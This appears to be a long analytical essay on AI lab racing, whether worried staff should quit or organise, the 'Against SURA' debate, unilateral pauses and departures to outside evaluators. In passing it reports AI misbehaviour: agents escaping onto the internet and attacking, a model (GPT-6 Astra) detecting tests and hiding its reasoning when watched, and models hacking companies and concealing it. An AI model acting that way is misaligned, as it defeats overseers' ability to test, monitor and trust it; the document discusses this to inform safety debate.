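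The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more hopeful version, from a mathematical model of an AI race by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning. In one of its four outcomes, both sides would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. The middle column gives the same result if the payoff for racing alone falls from 10 to 6, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its own system. Neither lab then wants to race against a rival that has slowed down, and each needs only proof that the other has slowed.

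Embedded evaluators could supply that proof between American companies. The same article expresses doubt that anything comparable exists between countries. During the Cold War, countries could count each other's missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

All of this concerns labs, but it also affects how Ruth can defend her own work. That work is easier to defend if her lab is right to race. If the lab is wrong to race, her signature on the July letter doesn't make the work any better, and she has to argue instead that someone else would do it if she left, or that she can change things from inside.

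### The case against those who stay

The easiest accusation to make against executives who call for a slowdown is that they stand to profit from it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay, and some readers took the essay for marketing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would protect large companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. It also points out that Anthropic is paying one of its outside evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason not to offend its client.

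Staff can reply, as Coxon could, that a slowdown would normally make their shares less valuable. But a slowdown that binds everyone may preserve the leader's position, and investors might pay quite a lot for that. The wording of a proposal is better evidence of its purpose than its author's shareholdings. Expensive audits hurt small companies most, while a ceiling on capability restricts whoever is ahead, so Pachocki's limits are rather hard to explain as an attempt to shut out newcomers, though they would also stop a rival from overtaking.

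Another complaint is that labs can always cite a rival as an excuse not to slow down. If OpenAI and Anthropic reach an agreement, they can point to Meta, and if every American lab joins, they can point to China. Altman has given up part of this excuse. In September he wrote that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting to show the public that it is acting responsibly, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

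Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. He also wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer matters because it would show whether China's behaviour is the real obstacle, which a treaty would remove. If Amodei would oppose a pause even if China agreed to one, he should base his case on his other reasons: the benefits of AI and his confidence in building it safely.

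The last complaint is that a request without a deadline requires no sacrifice from the people making it. Neither the July letter nor OpenAI's proposed limits include a date. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, defended the letter by saying that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to work out how to do it. It is reasonable to prepare for a slowdown before knowing whether one will be needed. But this defense was stronger in July than it is now, because by November his own company's leaders were calling for limits.

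ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. The executives can fairly answer that they never promised to stop. But if pacing allows any number of new models, outsiders cannot tell whether it is happening.

Ruth could answer much of this criticism by setting a deadline for her request. She might tell her manager that she will move to safety work in six months unless the lab has agreed to a specific, checkable limit by then. She could lose a job she enjoys, so she would be risking much more than she does with a signature.

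### What a lab will do alone

Labs have slowed down on their own, though only briefly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It is unclear whether this was a second pause or the August one given a different date. Brockman also said that OpenAI had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and reassigned the engineers to protect its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

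OpenAI stopped and was still releasing advanced models that autumn, which refutes the strongest version of the claim that no lab can stop by itself. But it had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and many companies would suspend work on a product that had broken out and attacked somebody. Stopping for two weeks to fix a known fault is much easier than stopping for a year because the next model might have one.

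Anthropic's delay is a better test. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Dozens of technical staff had already moved, mainly from pretraining and two other teams that train or run models. For someone in Ruth's job, this is about the most direct effect a call for a slowdown has had so far.

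Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He thinks researchers need an extra year or two, though, and Anthropic would have to repeat the delay almost nine times to gain one year.

A lab can also use a short pause to invite a rival to slow down. With the payoffs in the middle column of the table, a lab that slows down for six weeks while its rival races gets 1 instead of 4 for 6/52 of the year, so it loses about 0.35 points. If the rival then joins in for the remaining 46 weeks, the lab gets 8 instead of 4 and gains about 3.5 points. The pause is worth trying if the chance that the rival follows is above about 10%. If the lab loses another full point when the rival doesn't follow, that chance has to be above about 30%.

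This works only if the rival can see the pause. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Evaluators inside each company could confirm that a training run had stopped. But Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because the labs want to protect their trade secrets.

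### Organising the staff

After Coxon resigned, a few employees began to organise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff started as an informal side project to win stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Straits Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on 10 September. She told people considering leaving that they could also ask how to use their leverage if they stayed.

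In November the blogger Scott Alexander proposed on Astral Codex Ten that AI staff form unions, or something close to one. An official union needs either recognition from the employer or a majority in a secret ballot, and Alexander did not expect them to bother with either. He thought they could get most of what they need from the protection US labour law gives to "concerted activity", two or more employees acting together over their conditions at work. They could call the group a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

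As Alexander explains it, under the National Labor Relations Act a company may not fire people for belonging to such a group, planning demands together, or striking over working conditions. It may hire replacements during a strike and keep them afterwards. Staff who strike over something unrelated to their work, such as a global pause, lose their protection against being fired. Alexander considered the argument that human extinction would worsen working conditions at AI companies, but concluded that it would probably fail because the harm must affect those conditions more than it affects everything else.

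Many safety demands do concern the workplace, though, such as those about whistleblower protection, the size of the safety team, and recursive self-improvement, which would automate the researchers' own jobs. Alexander thinks recursive self-improvement would be a popular first issue because it might attract colleagues who don't worry about extinction.

The Act excludes supervisors, a gap he does not discuss. Supervisors are those with the authority to hire, discipline or direct other employees using their own judgment, and a head of pretraining very likely counts as one. The people a lab would least like to lose may therefore have the least legal protection. The Act also does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London.

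Alexander thinks scarcity protects AI researchers better than the law does. He values a good researcher at tens of millions of dollars, and thinks no lab would want to fire dozens of them at once and have it reported in the national news. If he is right, a dozen top researchers who threaten to walk out together can bargain over almost anything. He warns that they could lose this leverage as soon as next year, if AI systems begin to do their work.

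Their willingness to act is more doubtful. Of the 1,134 people who had signed the July letter by the end of its first day, 267, nearly a quarter, did so anonymously, even though it made a mild request that their own chief executive might have signed. Some may have had good reasons, but a strike would require far more of them. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October is another reason for caution. Alexander believes the company's accusations of leaking were probably false, and that a union might have made OpenAI more careful.

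Complaining as a group is safer than complaining alone. Alexander's contacts say that one classic mistake is to raise a concern internally and then leak it to the press when nobody listens, because the company can easily guess who leaked it. Guessing is much harder when thirty people have signed the complaint.

Unions might also get around antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Two people told The New York Times that Anthropic and OpenAI both feared it would apply if they agreed to slow down together. Alexander says negotiations between unions get less scrutiny. He imagines that OpenAI's managers order a switch to a looped transformer, a design that passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and is harder to monitor. When staff object, Altman says that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. The staff then ask their counterparts at Anthropic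 whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If they say yes, Altman no longer has that reason to hurry.

In the table, the threatened strike has the same effect as the fine, but no government has to impose it. Alexander admits that this example may be only borderline legal. It would look worse if the two chief executives had quietly arranged it, and better if the demand had a plausible connection to working conditions. He would try it anyway, partly because the court case might last longer than the time left before AGI. Meta or the Chinese lab DeepSeek could also build the looped transformer while everyone else was on strike.

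### The precedent of Project Maven

Staff pressure has forced a change at a large AI company before. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. Google then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

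The employees had several advantages that Ruth and her colleagues lack. Google could grant the demand without waiting for a rival or a treaty. The contract was worth millions of dollars to a company with annual revenue of more than $100 billion. It also had an expiry date, so management had to decide by then, and everyone could see the decision. A slowdown at a frontier lab would affect its main product, and outsiders can't easily tell whether one has taken place.

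The victory was also limited. Project Maven carried on with other contractors, including the data company Palantir, and in 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. The staff changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon still got its software because companies, like employees, can be replaced.

In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees at the two companies signed a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both to resist the pressure. The letter applies the same idea as Alexander's pact between unions,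 since a refusal at one lab achieves little if the next one accepts.

Of the aims Alexander suggests for a union, the one most like the Maven demand is that labs bring in independent evaluators by a fixed date and give them the same access as employees. A lab can do this alone and at modest cost, and its staff would know whether it had. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised this access, so their staff would only be asking for a date.

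## The dispute over whether concerned staff must quit

Coxon's resignation made many of his former colleagues wonder whether they should quit too. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who later proposed unions for AI staff, argued in a post called "Against SURA" that they should not all do so. He does not object to slowing AI down. Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, names him as one of the people who worked on Plan A, a July scenario that recommends what the world should do about AI. Several people who replied to Alexander in November also want a slowdown, but they disagree with him about what worried people should do while nobody has agreed to one.

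### What SURA asks

SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander coined the label for a view he opposes, so its supporters might well have worded it differently. The definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, has three parts, each about people Alexander calls "alignment-pilled", roughly those convinced that aligning AI is both difficult and vital.

- Companies must stop on their own, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
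- Employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if they expect other countries to carry on.

Alexander adds that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

All three planks are unilateral, and Alexander had long preferred a conditional pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, which he published in March, is a comic dialogue about the difference. A supporter proposes that America and China agree to pause together and monitor each other's data centres. A red line would trigger the pause, green lines would define the safeguards needed to end it, and people could keep using existing AI. The opponent replies every time that America can't pause alone. By autumn Alexander was arguing with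 people on his own side who thought that a company, at least, should pause alone.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, does hold that concerned staff must quit. In a June interview, Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She had called Joe Carlsmith, who had recently joined the company, a sellout. But she also has a wider plan, since PauseAI US campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI.

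Alexander thought SURA had become the consensus among people who worry about AI, but Mowshowitz considers even a weak version a minority position and the full version rare. Other evidence supports him. 80,000 Hours has never told people to avoid the labs altogether, Soares exempted alignment researchers when he asked others to stop, and even Wiblin wanted lab staff to quit only "sometimes".

SURA also combines quitting with speaking out, which people can do separately. Rotblat stopped working on the bomb but agreed to keep his reasons secret. Hubinger said publicly that AI might kill everyone and continued working at Anthropic.

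### Plan A, Plan C and the case for staying

Alexander sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A covers those that work towards a global pause, and Plan C covers everything else. The version of Plan C that matters here is a fallback for a world in which the race continues. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) sets it out in four stages. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is an opponent of the plan, but his summary is clear:

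1. Careful companies race now, to get as far ahead of careless ones as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree among themselves to pause.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the careless companies catch up.

Alexander's argument against SURA, as Mowshowitz reconstructs it, goes roughly like this:

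1. A global pause would be the best outcome and is worth working for, but it probably won't happen.
2. Much of humanity's chance of a good outcome therefore comes from Plan C.
3. The two plans need different things. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs companies that take alignment seriously.
4. SURA asks those companies to stop and the worried staff to leave, which all but destroys Plan C.
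5. That sacrifice makes sense only on certain assumptions, such as that alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, that racing is wrong whatever it achieves, that it burns valuable time, or that resignations do a lot to bring about a pause.
6. SURA is in fact bad for Plan A as well, so the sacrifice doesn't even buy what it was meant to buy.

Someone could defend the sixth step by pointing out that labs have been asking for a slowdown partly because worried people work there. A lab that lost all of them would probably disclose less about its models and lobby harder against limits.

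A careful lab's lead matters because it gives the lab time to make its system safe before a careless rival catches up. Suppose the careful lab would build a dangerous AI in January and the rival would build one in October. The careful lab would have nine months for safety work. If its worried staff quit and this delayed the lab by four months, it would build its system in May and have only five months. The rival would still build its own in October, so the world would gain no time and would lose four months of safety work on the most relevant system.

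This assumes that the leader's progress doesn't help the rival. But rivals copy ideas, hire staff and raise money based on what the leader has shown to be possible, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If each month of delay for the leader delays the rival by half a month, the same exodus delays the rival from October to December. The careful lab then has seven months instead of nine, and everyone else has two more months to negotiate a pause. If the rival slows down as much as the leader, Plan C keeps its full lead despite the exodus.

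### When quitting does more good than harm

Let P be the chance that the world achieves Plan A. Let SA be the chance of a good outcome if it does, and SC the chance under Plan C if it doesn't. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

P × SA + (1 − P) × SC.

Suppose a wave of resignations raises the chance of Plan A by a, but lowers Plan C's chance of success by c. The overall chance becomes

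(P + a) × SA + (1 − P − a) × (SC − c).

Subtracting one from the other shows that the resignations help when

a(SA − SC) > (1 − P − a)c.

The left side is the benefit of moving some futures from Plan C to Plan A, and the right side is the damage in all the futures where no pause happens.

Mowshowitz reprints an exchange between Alexander and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. In it, Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and gives a really good Plan C a more than 90% chance of working. He expects a much worse Plan C than that, so SC must be lower. If everything short of doom counts as a good outcome, his overall chance of one is 75%. If we also assume that P is 10% and SA is 95%, which are not his figures, SC must be about 73%, since 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 73% is roughly 75%.

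The table's other column is for a pessimist who thinks alignment under Plan C will almost certainly fail. All the values in it are illustrative.

| | Built on Alexander's 25% chance of doom | Pessimist about Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Plan A (P) | 10% (illustration) | 10% (illustration) |
| Good outcome under Plan A (SA) | 95% (illustration) | 60% (illustration) |
| Good outcome under Plan C (SC) | 73% (follows from the 25%) | 10% (illustration) |
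| Rise in P from the resignations (a) | 2 points (illustration) | 2 points (illustration) |
| Largest fall in SC that still leaves a net benefit (c) | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| That fall as a share of SC | 0.7% | 11% |

Alexander and the pessimist reach different results in the last row. If both agree that the resignations would lower Plan C's chances by 5% in relative terms, those chances fall from 73% to about 69% on Alexander's figures, and the resignations reduce humanity's overall chances by almost 3 percentage points. On the pessimist's figures, Plan C's chances fall from 10% to 9.5%, and the resignations improve the overall chances by about half a point. The two could therefore agree about the effects of resignations and still give a friend opposite advice about whether to quit.

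A general exodus looks far worse on Alexander's figures. Suppose the careful labs would otherwise manage the really good version of Plan C, and losing all their worried staff lowers its chance of success from 90% to 73%. The exodus would then have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to about 80% to break even.

For one person, a and c are tiny, and only their ratio matters. On Alexander's figures, quitting is justified if it adds at least about four times as much to the chance of a pause as it takes from Plan C's chance of success. For the pessimist, the required ratio is 1.8. The ratio also depends on P, the existing chance of a pause. If P is 50% and Alexander's overall risk stays at 25%, the required ratio falls from four to about 1.25. Campaigners who think a treaty is achievable therefore have a better case for quitting than people who think it unlikely, even if they agree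 about everything else.

### Whether a short lead could be enough

In the same exchange, Habryka called it "extremely wild" to think anyone would solve alignment alone with an expected lead of 6 to 12 months. He was just as troubled that Alexander's side would stake everything on building the most powerful AI themselves.

His doubt can be put into numbers. If alignment would take ten years of ordinary research, a lab with a 12-month lead would have to work ten times faster, and a lab with a 6-month lead twenty times faster. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With a three-month lead, a lab would have to work forty times faster.

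No team of humans can do that, so Plan C relies on AI to do most of the research. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that success would mean stringing together imperfect fixes that hold just long enough for AI systems to take over the alignment work. With luck, the systems' good behaviour would then start to reinforce itself. Mowshowitz thinks this might work but lists several ways it could fail. Researchers don't know whether the method is viable even if done well, and he thinks the labs are currently not good enough to do it well. Even a lab that solved alignment might then use its AI in a way that dooms everyone. Others, who think along the lines of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, believe that alignment means hitting a very precise target on the first try, and that AI systems asked to find it would miss something essential.

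Mowshowitz also rejects a reason Alexander gave for optimism, that AI models inherit virtue because they learn to imitate people. He calls this "at best highly misleading".

Alexander derived his 90% from his overall estimate of doom, not from a detailed answer to any of this. He told Habryka that he started with his 25% chance of doom and took a little less than half of it, because a really good Plan C would be much better than what he expects. That is a sensible way to keep his estimates consistent, but it gives no reason to accept the 90% to anyone who doubts the 25%.

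The case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests that the quality of the labs' work is a serious problem. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Under Plan C, a lab has to hold back a far more valuable system for months while its rivals catch up. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection, which is roughly the situation Plan C would put it in.

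Alexander could reply that Plan C depends on careful labs and that OpenAI may not be one, which would narrow the plan to perhaps a single company. He could also argue against more safety staff leaving OpenAI, since it behaved this way after losing many of them.

Progress also seems to be getting faster. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a material risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks people have become too sure of such short timelines and that things might still look mostly normal in 2029. Short timelines hurt both plans, because governments have less time to negotiate and a lab that has to solve alignment during its lead will have done less of the groundwork. A six-month lead would also be more useful if AI could do ten years of research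 in that time. But *AI #194* also reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which is a weakness in a plan that needs AI to do that research.

### One resignation and a general exodus

Mowshowitz accepts much of Alexander's argument. He agrees that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that a large share of the good outcomes would come from Plan C. He thinks this is Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world should prepare for both plans, but not necessarily that each person or group should. He accepts that Plan C would suffer badly if every worried person left every lab, but doubts that this tells us much about the next resignation, which might help or harm Plan C. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to be good for both plans.

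Suppose that the first ten resignations raise the chance of a pause by 1 point, because they are news, and lower Plan C's chance of success by 0.1 points, because the labs can cope. Another ninety raise the chance of a pause by only 1 more point, because resignations are no longer news, and lower Plan C's chance by a further 3 points, because whole teams disappear. On the figures in the table built on Alexander's estimate, the first ten resignations raise humanity's overall chances by 0.13 points, which would make Mowshowitz right about the people who leave first. But all hundred together lower those chances by 2.3 points, so Alexander would be right about a mass exodus.

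Nobody knows how many concerned staff have already quit. By late October, Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* described a growing group who had felt compelled to quit in protest. The latest was David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety report on Astra, who admitted that resigning to sound the alarm had become "something of a cliché". Mowshowitz credits Coxon with tipping the debate, and thinks such resignations obviously work. Coxon's case does suggest that one resignation can affect what people talk about, but it is weaker evidence that the fiftieth would.

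Robinson's case shows that a later departure can still add something new. He isn't especially worried about extinction and complained instead about OpenAI's safety culture, so he may have reached people who had dismissed Coxon. A researcher who would only repeat what others have said has a weaker reason to go public, though she may have other reasons to leave.

Defenders of staying can cite Hirschman's point that exit weakens voice, which applies even to a single departure. But a researcher can still have influence after she quits, so the fair comparison is between what she could do inside and outside with the same effort. Kokotajlo, for example, has probably had more influence since he left OpenAI than he would have had as an employee.

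### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander, in "Against SURA", attacks a version of the unilateral pause that few would defend, and admits this deep in the post. Irving proposes a limited pause instead. A frontier lab would announce that it had stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It would move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and would start training again if its pause didn't lead others to pause.

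That removes much of Alexander's objection. If the careful lab is nine months ahead of its rival and pauses alone for three months, it resumes with a six-month lead, but its researchers have spent the pause on alignment. If a month of that work on today's models is worth half a month on a more dangerous one, the lab has lost the equivalent of six weeks. Mass resignations that cut the lead by the same three months would also leave the lab without the researchers.

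Moving staff to products is a weaker part of the proposal. It keeps the lab earning money, which makes investors more likely to accept a pause, but that money may fund a larger training run after the pause. Moving more of the staff to alignment instead would avoid this but cost the lab more.

Irving argues that a conditional pause is not simply easier in practice than a unilateral one, even though a lab that promises to stop only if its rivals do risks almost nothing. A lab pausing alone only has to decide which of its own projects to stop, and it can define these in terms of its existing teams. Keeping a conditional promise means judging whether rivals have really stopped and how they will respond to the lab's own choice, based on ambiguous signs that companies rarely act on.

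When the three months are over, Irving's lab still has to judge whether its rivals have paused, so that it knows whether to resume. But while two labs that are each waiting for the other to stop have nothing to check, Irving's lab will already have visibly paused, which gives rivals who want the pause to continue a reason to let it check on them.

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model is the closest thing so far to Irving's pause. In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said he hoped the company's steps would be useful to others. But the delay covered one model rather than all frontier training, and he didn't make its length depend on what rivals did. If he had offered to extend it for as long as OpenAI also waited, OpenAI's answer would have been informative.

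The third plank, which concerns countries, is harder to dismiss than the other two. An engineer who quits can't make her former employer stop, and a lab can't make its rival stop, but a government that bans AI progress at home can still bargain with other governments, restrict their supply of chips, or threaten them. Habryka even says that a country should be willing to risk war if a foreign lab is working towards superintelligence. Alexander replied that this matters in only a small fraction of possible worlds, those in which the American government is deeply worried about alignment and China's is not. If he is right, a government that worried would usually have another to negotiate with, so the country plank will seldom matter in practice.

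### If everyone reasoned this way

Buterin objects mainly to the kind of plan Plan C is, and less to its odds. He calls Alexander one of his heroes, and uses Alexander's older essays against him. In one of them, Alexander praised logical debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin uses the same idea to ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Most people in a conflict believe they are on the good side, so a rule that lets the good side use ruthless methods lets everybody use them.

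Buterin thinks Plan C is such a method. He compares it with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted his own side to dominate. Alexander's version is far more thoughtful, but Buterin thinks both amount to the same argument, that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we must build it first.

Suppose Lab A is 24 months from dangerous AI and Lab B is 30 months away. Lab A considers itself the careful one and works 25% faster to extend its lead. It now needs 19.2 months, so its lead grows from 6 months to 10.8. But Lab B also considers itself the careful one and speeds up by 25%, so it needs 24 months. Lab A's lead is now 4.8 months, down from the original 6, and dangerous AI arrives almost five months sooner.

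Alexander's best answer is that Plan C tells only careful labs to race. But in practice a lab can only follow the rule "race if you believe you are careful", and people at both OpenAI and Anthropic can believe that about their own lab. Some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust it to be careful, so each company's racing depends partly on its opinion of the other.

SURA seems to pass the same test too easily. If everyone followed it, everyone would stop and the problem would be solved, but Alexander is worried about the people who won't follow it. A rule that works only if everyone obeys it is not much help to someone who knows that Meta or a Chinese lab won't.

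Under a conditional pause, all the labs can stop if every lab adopts it and can verify what the others are doing. If some refuse, the labs that adopted it haven't fallen behind. It can still fail if every lab waits for another to stop first. Irving's limited pause addresses that by having one lab go first, for a period it can tolerate. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his argument, and his objection applies much more strongly to racing to extend a lead than to staying at a lab to do safety work.

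### Disagreements about fact and about duty

Much of this dispute is about facts: how likely a global pause is, how hard alignment will be, whether a lab would use its lead to work on safety, how much its progress helps rivals, and what effect one more resignation would have. Better evidence could at least partly settle some of these questions. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), discussion alone brought two LessWrong users, Herd and cousin_it, much closer together. They exchanged statements in private, persuaded each other on many points, and revised the statements until neither wanted to change anything more. But they were discussing where people should put money and effort, which are easier to split than a job.

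The disagreement about duty is separate because the formula doesn't include duty. Mowshowitz calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule even if the results are good. He entirely rejects the defence that someone else would do it anyway. Someone who agrees with Williams about George, or with Kutz about the bomber crews, could accept every number in Alexander's column of the table and still refuse to take part.

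Alexander argued that this reasoning would also rule out using frontier AI, since customers help pay for the race too. Mowshowitz was appalled by the comparison, and the difference in scale supports him. Alexander values a good researcher at tens of millions of dollars. Even at $20 million, one researcher is worth the yearly fees of more than 80,000 subscribers paying $20 a month. The researcher also aims to make the next model more capable, whereas a subscriber may only want help with a spreadsheet. Alexander's comparison does show that nobody could live by a duty never to contribute at all.

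Mowshowitz doesn't believe in such an absolute duty either. He says he is not a deontologist, and that people must sometimes be willing to do something slightly evil for a good enough reason. But he thinks people who work on dangerous AI should admit they are doing this. So he and Alexander disagree mainly about how good the reason has to be, and he says their practical differences are smaller than they first appear. Elmore seems to think the rule has no exceptions, a view much further from both of theirs.

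### Capabilities researchers and safety researchers

SURA treats capabilities and safety staff alike, but the arguments on both sides affect them very differently.

If Ruth does pretraining at a lab she considers careless, even Alexander's reasoning gives her no grounds to stay. Plan C depends on careless labs moving slowly, and she is speeding one up. She would help Plan C by resigning, and help it more by joining the careful lab's safety team. She could still hope to change her employer's mind, but that is a common argument for staying and doesn't depend on Plan C.

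If Ruth works at a lab she considers careful, whether she should quit depends on how much its progress helps other labs. Suppose that a six-month lead adds 10 points to Plan C's chance of success, so each day of lead adds about 0.06 points. If the lab can replace Ruth at once, it loses one day of lead a year when she leaves. Given the ratio of four from Alexander's figures, her resignation would have to raise the chance of a global pause by more than 0.2 points to make up for a single year's loss. That is a lot for one person, and a quiet resignation would be unlikely to do it. But if rivals pick up the lab's advances almost as fast as it makes them, her work adds little to the lead and mostly brings the danger closer for everyone.

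Ruth also needs good reason to believe that her lab will stop racing when the time comes. A lead does nothing for alignment if the lab uses it to build an even more capable model. She could ask her managers what result would make them stop, who would decide, and how much computing power they would then give to safety research. If nobody can tell her, the lab may not have the plan she is relying on. And since Plan C needs alignment research as well as a lead, she has to explain why she shouldn't move to that research now, as Irving wants whole teams to do.

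A safety researcher has a much better case for staying. She does little to speed up the race unless her methods also make models more useful, and Plan C needs people like her there when the lab reaches the dangerous stage. If ten of a lab's thousand researchers are worried and the lab divides computing power by head count, those ten control 1% of it, a small share that may fall to zero if they all leave. Irving's pause needs them too, because moving people to alignment won't help much if everyone who understood it has quit.

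Her case for staying is weaker if the lab ignores her results, or if she could do the same research elsewhere. The Astra testers did their job and OpenAI released the model anyway. A safety researcher in that position can still improve the next test, but she can't count restraining the lab as a reason to stay. The public may also learn more from her resignation than from Ruth's, because she can disclose what the tests found, as far as the law allows.

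Alexander later accepted that the exchange had not resolved the dispute, but it had put him in touch with people organising on both sides, and Astral Codex Ten then published advice for each. It advises staff who stay to organise. It suggests that those thinking of quitting first speak to Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice, because they may have options they haven't considered, such as threatening to leave unless the lab meets a particular demand. If they do quit, Alexander wants them to draw public attention to their departure, as Coxon did.

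## Leaving for outside evaluation and governance

A researcher who quits a lab can keep working on the same problem elsewhere. In late August 2026, Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team and Joe Benton left Anthropic's, within about a week of each other. Both went to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and assesses their risks. Coxon resigned later, so he can't have caused either move. Benton had planned to write about his decision at some point, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it that week.

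METR's founder, Beth Barnes, did alignment research at OpenAI before starting the project with Paul Christiano in 2022, according to an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*.

### What they wanted from the outside

At DeepMind, Engels studied the later stages of training and stress-tested models' alignment, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He enjoyed the work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reprinted in part, he wrote of a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years. He couldn't say how likely this was, but wanted development to go slowly enough for safety research to keep up. According to The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, recent incidents in which models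 hacked companies and hid their actions worried him because they showed that current models aren't aligned enough to build their successors safely. He didn't think the incidents were especially dangerous in themselves.

Engels plans to study where misalignment comes from in training, whether current remedies are sufficient, and whether researchers are on track to solve alignment. His stated reasons explain why he works on these questions better than they explain why he had to leave DeepMind to study them. The origins of misalignment are probably easier to study inside a lab, where a researcher may be able to examine the training data or retrain a model without some of it. But if a DeepMind employee announced that the industry was on track, few outsiders would believe him, because he would be vouching for his own employer. According to NDTV's *'Immense Harm In 5 Years'*, Engels also thinks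 METR's work is not sufficient and wants more organisations to hold the companies to account.

Benton (2026) gave a clearer reason for leaving in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*: a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. In a post reprinted in The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits, claims companies racing to build machines* (2026), he added that the public heard about the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet. He is optimistic that researchers can build the technical means to control the pace of AI, but he thinks political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that agree to hold back together. He doubts that the will can develop "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". At METR he wants to show that independent checks are possible, which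 no Anthropic employee, however honest, can do.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). When AVERI launched in January 2026, he told reporters that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). He said he had learned at OpenAI that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts, so they "kind of write their own rules" (reprinted in Briefly's *Former OpenAI policy chief debuts new institute called AVERI*).

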